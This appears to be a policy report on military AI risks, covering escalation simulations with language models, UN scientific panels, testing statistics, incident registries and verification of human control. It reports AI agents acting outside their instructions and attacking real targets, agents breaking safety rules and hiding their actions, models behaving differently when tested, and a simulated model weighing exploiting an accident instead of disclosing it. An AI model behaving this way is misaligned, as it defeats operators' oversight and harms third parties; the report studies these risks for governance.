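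The United States proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. The Arms Control Association reported that China said it had "no interest" in the talks and saw them as an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament on to others. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the conditions for such a dialogue were lacking. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, was more hopeful, saying in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) that the five share a growing interest in reducing nuclear risks despite their divisions.

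A joint statement on human control by the five permanent members might be a realistic first result. The United States made one with China in 2024 and has made another with France and Britain, so Russia is the only one of the five that has joined neither. A joint statement would do little to prevent a false warning, but it would give the five a reason to explain to each other what their officers actually check.

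### Automated systems that escalate a crisis

Two armies could also stumble into a war through conventional weapons that react to each other. Suppose that two countries dispute a stretch of coast, and both have deployed patrol drones and automated air defences there:

1. A drone drifts off course, and the other side's air defence shoots it down.
2. Software on the drone's side treats this as the start of an attack and fires at the radar that guided the shot.
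3. The air defence network responds by striking the site that launched the missile, where soldiers die.
4. Commanders on both sides learn of the exchange after it has happened. Each sees its own system's actions as defensive, and leaders face public pressure to retaliate.

The next step is especially dangerous if either country has nuclear weapons. Pakistan says that "dual-capable" missiles, which can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, appeared in its 2025 conflict with India. A country under attack from such missiles cannot tell which kind of warhead is coming.

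There is no confirmed case of two armies' automated systems escalating a conflict in this way, but financial markets offer a partial parallel. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. The fall in the most heavily traded futures contract stopped after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Two hostile armies have no equivalent authority that could pause their systems.

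Governments would have to build the pause into their own rules. A government could allow its systems to shoot down incoming missiles and drones automatically, but require a person to approve any strike on another country's territory or crew. This would stop the escalation at the second step and still let a ship defend itself. A hotline of the kind Jiang proposes would help leaders establish afterwards what had happened, but it would be too slow to interrupt the exchange. The main objection is that a government waiting for approval may lose its launchers, and it cannot be sure that its rival is waiting too.

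### The King's College simulations

Some researchers have studied escalation by having language models play national leaders. Studies from 2024 found that the models of that time tended to escalate in simple war games, and in one of them were more aggressive than human experts. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a more elaborate experiment, which became widely known for its 95% figure.

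In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play games in which two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a hidden number up to 1,000, and the models saw only descriptions in words. Several rules affected the results:

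- **Territory:** the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead won the game outright.
- **Threats:** a threat to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon.
- **Accidents:** any nuclear-level move carried a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the player who made the move knew that this was an accident.
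- **Deadlines:** 12 games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, though many of them ended sooner, and the other nine could run to 40.

The 95% figure refers to the 20 of 21 games in which at least one side made a move numbered 450 or higher. Payne calls this "tactical nuclear use". Move 450 is a limited nuclear strike, but two of the higher-numbered moves, 850 and 950, are only threats, so a nuclear weapon was not necessarily used in all 20 games. The paper also gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, a milder measure. Pravda.Ru described the figure as "nuclear blackmail or escalation", which matches neither definition. In the one game below the threshold, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

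The models differed considerably. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear-level move, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time.

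These results do not predict what a state would do. A real leader who orders a nuclear strike may die in the response, along with family and millions of citizens, while a model only loses a game. The simulation also left out advisers, allies, and officers who might refuse an order. Its rules rewarded the bolder side and made large threats more valuable once someone had crossed the nuclear threshold, so a model that escalated may have been playing well. The instructions sometimes encouraged escalation too. One scenario included a warning that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation", and the fixed profile of one of the two leaders described an unpredictable character with a high tolerance for risk.

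Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He also argues against taking too much comfort from the fact that no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. That may be partly luck, since we can only study crises that ended without nuclear use.

The experiment is more useful as a warning about how to test software that advises people. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 typically went no further than deploying tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it passed 450 in every game and won 75% of them. An army that had tested it only without a deadline would have judged it a cautious adviser. The deadline games also used different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

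After an accident, a player could have used its public statement to admit that the move was unintended, but some models considered exploiting the confusion instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that one accident had given it a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. If officers relied on such a model in a crisis, it might advise them against using a hotline to explain an accident. All three models are now several generations old, so armies would have to repeat such tests on the models they use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, from August 2026, extends the tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

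### Armed groups with AI-enabled weapons or expertise

An armed group could benefit from AI in two ways. It could buy commercial drones and add software that recognises targets, so that the drones keep attacking after defenders jam the radio link. Or it could ask a capable model for help with work its members do not understand, such as breaking into a power company's network or producing a biological weapon.

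Terrorist groups use new technology, but most of the evidence concerns uses simpler than autonomous or biological weapons. In the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026), a report on a Security Council meeting that February, the UN's acting counter-terrorism chief, Alexandre Zouev, describes the growing use of AI and other technologies to radicalise and recruit people, including children. Another UN official said that terrorists' use of drones had become a priority for many governments. Neither described a group that had combined AI and drones into an autonomous weapon, or one that had used AI to make a biological weapon. An autonomous drone is the more likely danger in the near term, because a group can assemble one from ordinary products. A biological weapon could kill far more people, but even with AI's help,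 a group would need materials, equipment and practical skill to make one.

The most direct way to keep a group from gaining expertise through AI is to limit access to dangerous capabilities. Developers can test a model before release, block dangerous requests, and give the full version only to vetted laboratories and security teams. These measures work only if every leading developer adopts them, and once a company has published a model for download, it cannot take the copies back. Governments therefore also need controls on materials and equipment, which a group would have to obtain even with perfect instructions.

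Limits on AI models would do little against the drones, because software that recognises people or vehicles is already widely available. Police work, export controls on components and physical defences around likely targets would help more. At the February meeting, Russia's representative urged the United States to keep commercial satellite terminals, such as Starlink's, away from terrorists. This could also help, because a satellite company can cut off a customer, which the publisher of a downloadable model cannot do.

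Agreement is easier to reach on terrorism than on the other dangers. The American representative called counter-terrorism "a prime example of where we can, and have, come together". This improves the prospects of the measure Morocco suggested, which is modelled on resolution 1540.

### A system that acts outside its instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which shows that a capable AI system can act against a real target outside its instructions. This evidence is direct, and stronger than any available on AI and nuclear warning. But the agents belonged to a company and had no access to weapons, so it is much less certain what a military system would do or how far it would get.

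A military version might resemble the hypothetical American agent that broke into Chinese servers while guarding a network. Such an agent has a broad task but lacks the permissions to finish it, so it looks for a way around the restrictions. If the other government mistakes the intrusion for a deliberate attack, the danger is the same as in any other crisis between automated systems.

Notifying the other government, for instance by hotline, can help with the last step, but only if the operators notice the problem in time. Shared records would also help scientists learn from incidents.

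A rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons might not be enough against a very capable AI system. Pravda.Ru reports that some researchers fear an advanced AI with a vague goal, such as protecting the country, could try to persuade its operators to strike. Two-key procedures would offer limited protection against such a system, because it could mislead both officers with the same false information. This scenario is speculative. The models in Payne's simulation did mislead their opponents, but the game encouraged deception by letting them announce one action and take another.

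Physical separation is the most dependable measure against unauthorised action because it works whether or not the system follows its instructions. Governments can isolate launch systems, which need few connections, but they cannot fully isolate an agent that defends a network, because it has to be connected to do its work. They would need to give such an agent narrow permissions, keep a log of its actions that it cannot alter, and require a person to approve anything it does outside its own network.

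## How scientists could assess the risks of military AI

Much of the evidence on these dangers comes from commercial models, war games and civilian incidents, because armies publish very little about how their AI performs. Outside scientists can show that a language model escalated a simulated crisis, but not how often the software used in a real air campaign mistakes a school for a barracks. As a result, governments are arguing about limits on these systems when nobody has compared their failure rates.

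### What an assessment needs

If governments asked scientists how often targeting software marks civilian buildings as military, the scientists would first need to agree on what counts as an error. If the software recommends a clinic as a target and an officer rejects the recommendation, one army might record a software failure and another a success of human control. The two armies could run identical software and report very different error rates.

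Scientists would need access to the software or to results from tests of it. Test results are less sensitive than the software itself, but outsiders have to trust whoever ran the tests and know which tests they left out. Scientists would also need records from real operations, including mistakes that officers caught in time. An army that investigates only the strikes that killed civilians won't learn how often its officers catch the software's mistakes.

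Tests should resemble wartime conditions, with smoke, damaged buildings, old photographs, tired staff and an enemy who uses decoys. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, not just the model. The Panel was writing about civilian AI, but the point applies at least as strongly to an officer with two minutes per target. The Panel also found that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. This is a problem for military AI because human oversight is the safeguard that nearly every government offers.

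Finally, the scientists must be able to report unwelcome results without losing their access or jobs, and those results must reach someone who can act on them. The Security Council has no regular channel for such advice. For many findings, though, the most useful reader would be a procurement official or the lawyer who reviews a new weapon, since either could stop a purchase.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

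The UN's Scientific Panel meets several of these conditions for civilian AI. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement.

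The UN chose the Panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). They include scientists from all five permanent members of the Security Council and from India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The UN provides a secretariat but does not review or approve the findings.

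The Panel reviews existing research and does not run its own experiments. It produces a summary report each year and briefs on particular subjects when it sees a need. The summary report should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months of work. It warned that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

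The first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed on 21 September and dealt with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, and wider research. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The Panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), said that the Panel was not predicting a severe loss of control, but that uncertainty about the risk was not evidence of safety.

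The brief appeared about two months after the attack, which shows how quickly scientists can work when the people involved disclose what happened. If the agents had belonged to an army, the Panel would probably have had no disclosures to work from, and its mandate would have stopped it from examining the case anyway.

The Panel's reports feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet for up to two days a year. The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants called for an inclusive system of governance and for a move from abstract ethics to practical steps, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). In written submissions before the session, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first,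 which suggests that many governments want the means to judge AI for themselves.

The chairs of the 2027 session will consult governments on "common understandings" about what should come first. These will not bind anyone.

### What the Panel's mandate excludes

The preamble of the UN General Assembly resolution that founded both bodies restricts their work to "the non-military domain", so neither can study how armed forces use AI.

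Negotiators tightened this wording over the summer of 2025. In the second draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that promised the two bodies. In the third draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. A panel could perhaps have argued that this focus did not prohibit it from considering military AI. The fourth draft, from July, removed that argument by limiting the bodies' activities to non-military AI as well.

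A lawyer might still object that a preamble normally guides how a resolution is read and does not impose rules of its own. The Panel has not made this argument. In its preliminary report, it treats the limit as explicit and leaves out military applications, autonomous weapons and, where they concern the military, malicious uses of chemical and biological technology.

The exclusion therefore covers some of the questions states disagree on most. The Panel cannot assess how often targeting software is wrong, how autonomous weapons behave around civilians, how AI affects the reliability of nuclear warning, or whether officers under pressure question a machine's advice. It can still study the commercial models that armies buy. For example, it could presumably report that a frontier model often misreads satellite photographs, but not what happened when an air force used that model to choose targets.

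The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. But widening the mandate to include military AI would carry risks. Excluding it probably made the Panel easier for armed states to accept, and a dispute over weapons could destroy the trust that lets scientists from rival countries sign the same report.

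A separate scientific group under the UN General Assembly's process on military AI might be safer. That process, which began with the Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), has no scientific body of its own.

### Three ways to organise scientific advice

A military counterpart to the Panel could follow several existing models, which differ mainly in what the scientists may see.

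| | Climate panel | Chemical weapons advisory board | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scientists see | Published research | Published research, plus what the treaty body shares | The AI models themselves, often before release |
| What they do | Assess the evidence | Advise the head of the treaty body | Run their own tests |
| Who can act on it | Governments in climate talks | Members of a binding treaty | The British government and the developers |
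| Main obstacle with military AI | Armies publish little | No comparable treaty exists | The owner can refuse access |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews thousands of published studies. Governments then approve its summary line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. The UN's AI Panel adopted the review of published research but not the government approval. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), a separate review by more than 100 experts, did the same. Its advisers were nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries).

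This model works for the climate because scientists anywhere can measure the same atmosphere without asking permission, whereas only the army that owns a targeting system has its records. Climate scientists face a smaller version of this problem, since governments' reports of military emissions are patchy. A climate-style panel on military AI would know least about the most important systems, though it could still do useful work on published war games, court cases and commercial models.

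The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts. The board answers technical questions from the organisation's director-general, while separate staff carry out inspections. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the director-general asked the board about new types of nerve agent and received its advice within a few months. In 2019 the treaty's members added these agents, known as Novichoks, to the list of substances under the strictest controls. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, had made one of the proposals for the new list.

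The board's advice was useful because a treaty already existed and its members had a procedure for changing it. Military AI has no such treaty or procedure. The nearest equivalent is the CCW's expert group, which consists largely of government delegates and has no standing scientific board. If the group finishes an instrument by 2028, it could add a small board at little cost to advise when new technology has made a definition or a testing rule obsolete.

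### What direct access reveals

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 1 December 2026, the institute published a result that no review of other people's research could have produced.

The institute had spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre checked the design without finding a complete way in, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models started without login details and had to recover a stored form of an administrator's password from the most protected part of the network. Unlike in the institute's earlier tests, nobody had planted a weakness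 for them to find.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would complete the simulation. Even the specialists who designed the network were therefore wrong about what the newest models could do until they tested them.

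Access also let the institute find out why the models succeeded. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in earlier tests. The institute also found that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models skip steps they should have had to complete before reaching internal servers. Someone who had seen only the score of 12 out of 12 would not have known about this error.

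Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off. The network had automated protection but no security team to notice and respond to intruders, it was smaller than most companies' networks, and one important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The result is strong evidence of what these models can do against a hardened network that no one is guarding, but much weaker evidence about a guarded military network. The institute thinks the models' real abilities probably exceed what it measured.

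The institute depends on others for this access. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American authorities judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Anthropic then stopped British officials from examining Claude Mythos 5.1.

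The US government reversed the policy in October after British lobbying. Rozen dates the news to 11 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. From 10 to 13 November, the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that the access would continue but said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

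Britain is one of the closest allies of the United States, and it was asking to test commercial products. If it could lose access for weeks, a UN body would be very unlikely to get permission to test an American, Chinese or Russian weapon. Any plan for assessing military AI has to work without the owner's cooperation, or at least give the owner reasons to cooperate.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure would prove

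Even complete access would leave a statistical problem. Suppose that an army wants to show that a drone's recognition software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true error rate were exactly one in 1,000, the software would get any single trial right with a probability of 0.999, and *n* independent trials in a row with a probability of 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The army needs enough trials that such software would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect record:

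0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Statisticians use the "rule of three": a tester needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p*. For a rate below one in 1,000, the army would need about 3,000 perfect trials, or about 4,700 trials if one failed. For a rate below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 perfect trials.

Showing that a system is dangerous takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British test network in all twelve attempts, which was plenty to show that it could defeat the network's defenses. But if a drone behaved correctly in twelve trials out of twelve, its owner could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 22% of the time.

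An error rate of one in 1,000 would still have meant about 13 errors across the 13,000 or so targets that American forces struck early in the war with Iran. Whether anyone died as a result would have depended on the officers who checked the targets.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble combat use. Suppose the army ran all 3,000 trials in open country, but one combat use in ten takes place in a town, where the software fails once in 20 uses. Even if it never fails anywhere else, it will fail once in 200 uses overall, five times the rate the army believes it has ruled out, and the perfect test record would not reveal this. The trials must also be independent of each other. If engineers show the software 100 scenes 30 times each, they have run 3,000 trials but learned about only 100 scenes.

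A hostile army makes the risks harder to assess because it looks for conditions in which the software fails. Soldiers might discover that a certain arrangement of tarpaulins makes a missile truck look like a bus. They might also put a heat source in a bus so that a drone attacks it and the drone's owner is blamed. The failure rate then depends on how often they use these tricks, which can't be predicted from the average failure rate in past trials. An army can hire specialists to try to deceive its own software before an enemy does. They will find some weaknesses, but they can't estimate how many tricks they missed.

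The Scientific Panel warned that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising tests and can produce misleading results in them. A simple recognition program in a drone will not do this, but a frontier model that advises a headquarters might behave better in an exercise than in a war. The army also has to restart its testing after any substantial update.

Testing is still useful because it can reject a bad system quickly and show which of two versions is worse. An army can also rely more on its test results if it uses a system only in the conditions where it tested it. If the drone's 3,000 trials all took place in open country by day, commanders could forbid its use in towns and at night. The ICRC wants limits on where and how long an autonomous weapon operates, mainly to protect civilians. Those limits would also make claims about the weapon's reliability easier to believe.

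### Ways round military secrecy

A government could begin by asking its own scientists to examine a military AI system and its test records. These scientists would have security clearance but no job in the weapons programme, and they would publish a short summary without secret details. The United States has done this with nuclear weapons. In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, reviewed secret research on how the plutonium cores of American warheads age. It reported in an unclassified summary that most types of core would last at least a century.

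A dozen scientists would add little to the risk of a leak, though officers will object that every additional person with access adds some. The companies that build the software already have many employees with such access. Officers will also object that even a careful summary may show an enemy where to probe, so the summary could leave out error rates and describe what the army tested and whether the scientists found the tests adequate.

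The more serious problem is trust between countries. Beijing has little reason to believe a reassuring summary from scientists the Pentagon selected, and Washington would be just as skeptical of a Chinese one. Experts with security clearances can improve their own country's military decisions, and perhaps reassure its parliament and allies, but they will do little to reassure a rival.

Rivals could, however, agree on how to test. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares present AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she wants to connect the UN Panel with the international network of government testing institutes so they can jointly define what to measure. Scientists also made secure testing facilities a research priority in *The 2026 Singapore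 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026). Both efforts concern AI in general, but armies could use the methods.

Governments could agree to test vehicle-recognition software under conditions such as bad weather, damaged vehicles, civilian traffic and deliberate deception, and agree on how to count errors. Each army would then test its own systems at home. To check that their laboratories get comparable results, several countries could test the same harmless system, such as an openly available model that none of them uses in a weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does something similar when it sends laboratories test samples to identify before it allows them to analyse real ones.

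Military planners could reasonably object that a published test helps the enemy, who will look for whatever it omits, and that manufacturers will tune their systems to pass it. Governments could address both concerns by sharing the test categories and scoring while each army keeps its test scenes secret and replaces them regularly. An enemy would learn that the army tests for deception, which it would have guessed, but not which deceptions work. The method still cannot show that an army ran the tests honestly, so it would immediately benefit only armies that want to know whether their weapons work and lack the experience to find out.

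A registry of failures would need less cooperation before anything goes wrong. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern machine learning, proposed an international body to set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks and to record containment failures. Until better methods exist, the scientists want developers to keep such models off the internet by default. Organisations would have to report failures to the body, which would "eventually" publish them to support learning and accountability, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*.

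By then, other companies besides OpenAI also had incidents to report. According to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn*, Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during testing, Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and a Meta model had hacked one. The UN Panel had argued in September that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

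CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun did not sign the letter and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential dangers. This is a reasonable criticism of some conclusions drawn from the incidents, but it hardly weakens the case for a registry, because engineers also learn from failures. Aviation became safer partly because airlines and investigators shared their findings after crashes. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, told the broadcaster ABC that countries could report incidents jointly without adopting a single regulatory system. This may matter to the United States, which rejects international control of AI but whose task force said in October that developers must report security incidents.

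The scientists' registry would eventually be public, and an army would almost certainly refuse to take part on those terms, so a military version would have to be confidential. It would also need a definition of an incident that covers more than disasters. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), a proposal for civilian developers, offers a useful definition. A developer would state in advance why its system is safe enough to release. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to the government within 24 hours. If an army had claimed that its drone does not mistake ambulances for military trucks, it would have to report the first such mistake even if the operator stopped the attack.

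The military objection to sharing reports of failures is the strongest of all, because each report describes a weakness. An enemy who read that a drone confuses two kinds of vehicle would start disguising one as the other. Armies could reduce the danger by fixing the fault before reporting it and by leaving out the system's name, the place and the date. "Recognition software failed when snow covered the vehicle's markings" would be enough to prompt another army to check its own system. Governments already exchange confidential reports about faults in civil nuclear power stations through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a similar exchange between rival companies about threats involving frontier AI, though the forum's six members are all American firms that don't expect to fight a war against each other.

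Armies would probably share reports with allies first, and they would surely leave out some of their worst failures. Confidentiality would also reduce the accountability that the 400 scientists wanted. Aviation deals with this by keeping safety investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents, separate from legal proceedings over blame. Armies would need the same separation. After a strike like the one in Minab, a confidential report could warn other armies within weeks that old target files had passed an automated check. A different investigation, with public findings, could establish who was responsible for the deaths.

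## Whether states would comply and how others could check

An army gives up an advantage when it reports its failures honestly or keeps to a limit that its rival ignores. According to UNN, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the A Coruña summit in February 2026 that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they need responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. Game theorists use the term for a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

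### Why both sides race

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each either hold back, for instance by requiring a person to approve every strike, or race to field weapons that need no approval. Higher numbers mean a better result for the state concerned.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

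If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Exchanging promises does not help, because A still gains by racing once B has promised to hold back.

Now suppose that a state that breaks an agreement has a probability *q* of being caught and then pays a penalty *c*. Racing against a restrained rival is now worth 4 − *qc* on average, so holding back is the better reply if:

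3 > 4 − *qc*, which means *qc* > 1

The penalty has to exceed 2 if others would catch half of all violations, and 10 if they would catch only one in ten, which is far more than anything else at stake in the game. When verification is weak, the penalty therefore has to be very harsh, and governments may not be willing to impose it.

False accusations mean the penalty must be larger. If an honest state is wrongly penalized with probability *f*, it can expect only 3 − *fc* from holding back, and the condition becomes (*q* − *f*)*c* > 1. With *q* at 50% and *f* at 30%, the penalty has to exceed 5, compared with 2 if there were no false accusations.

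Someone also has to impose the penalty. If both states are racing, neither is likely to punish the other, so a state that expects its rival to race will still race too. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust.

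### When the race also endangers the racer

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their paper is about frontier AI development, where a race could threaten both countries.

A small change to the game produces the same result. Suppose that each state that races causes an expected loss of *L* to both states, because it might lose control of what it builds. If the other state holds back, racing is worth 4 − *L* and holding back is worth 3. If the other state races, racing is worth 2 − 2*L* and holding back is worth 1 − *L*. If *L* is greater than 1, holding back is better in both cases, so each state should hold back even if nobody would catch or punish it for racing.

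This works only if governments believe the danger is that large. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) models two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It concludes that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but that only detection deters a state that aims to build AGI first. Verification also becomes a weaker deterrent when AGI appears close, because rivals have less time left to punish a cheat. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) rejects such agreements altogether and stresses how much AI could amplify a state's power.

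Martin and Kelly's argument applies only partly to military AI. A drone that attacks without approval mainly endangers the people below it, not the government that launched it, so *L* is small for that government. An army that is losing a war will focus on the drone's advantages and give little weight to the risks. *L* is much larger for software that might mistake a harmless event for a missile attack, because the resulting war could destroy both countries.

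The American and Chinese statement of 2024 on human control over nuclear use fits this pattern. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, each government thought the policy was sensible for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. Agreements like that one need little checking. Verification matters most for autonomous weapons and targeting software, where a side that shows restraint may put itself at a disadvantage.

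### Why inspectors cannot simply look

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. Experts on both sides could check such a measurement against physics. There is no comparable instrument for AI, and methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to settle an argument between rivals.

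A drone that needs an operator's command to fire can look identical to one that does not. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that autonomy may be just a software setting. Inspectors could ask to read the code, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armies to refuse. An army that agreed could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. It could also keep copies elsewhere, since software is easy to copy.

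An army can also use a model built for civilian logistics or surveillance to choose targets, so finding the model on a military computer is weak evidence that the army does so. The best proof of human control would be the video an officer saw and the orders that followed, but armies classify such records because they reveal military tactics.

### Checking attacks after they happen

Altmann, a retired physicist at TU Dortmund University, thinks that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack by itself. In 2013 he and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed checking human control afterwards:

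1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the responsible operator and commander. The drone separately records events such as a missile launch, with the time.
2. Software turns each record into a short code, called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
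3. The station sends its code to the drone, which stores it. This is evidence that the operator had a working link to the drone.
4. A treaty organisation collects the codes, while the army keeps the records.
5. Months later, when the records are no longer useful to an enemy, the organisation asks for some of them and checks that they still produce the same codes.

The organisation could check attacks at random or when something looked suspicious. If 1% of an army's recorded attacks had no human approval, checking 100 at random would give the organisation a 63% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and checking 300 would give it a 95% chance. In the game above, *q* would then be high enough for a fairly modest penalty to work. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that such records, together with inspections and ordinary intelligence work,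 would make cheating not worth the risk.

The obvious way to cheat is to leave an attack off the list. Sampling the list would not reveal the omission, so investigators would have to compare the list with wreckage, witness accounts and video. The method also needs a different design for drones that destroy themselves when they attack, which are now used heavily in the war in Ukraine. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before impact, but an enemy could prevent this by jamming the link. He acknowledges that researchers still need to study ways of cheating systematically.

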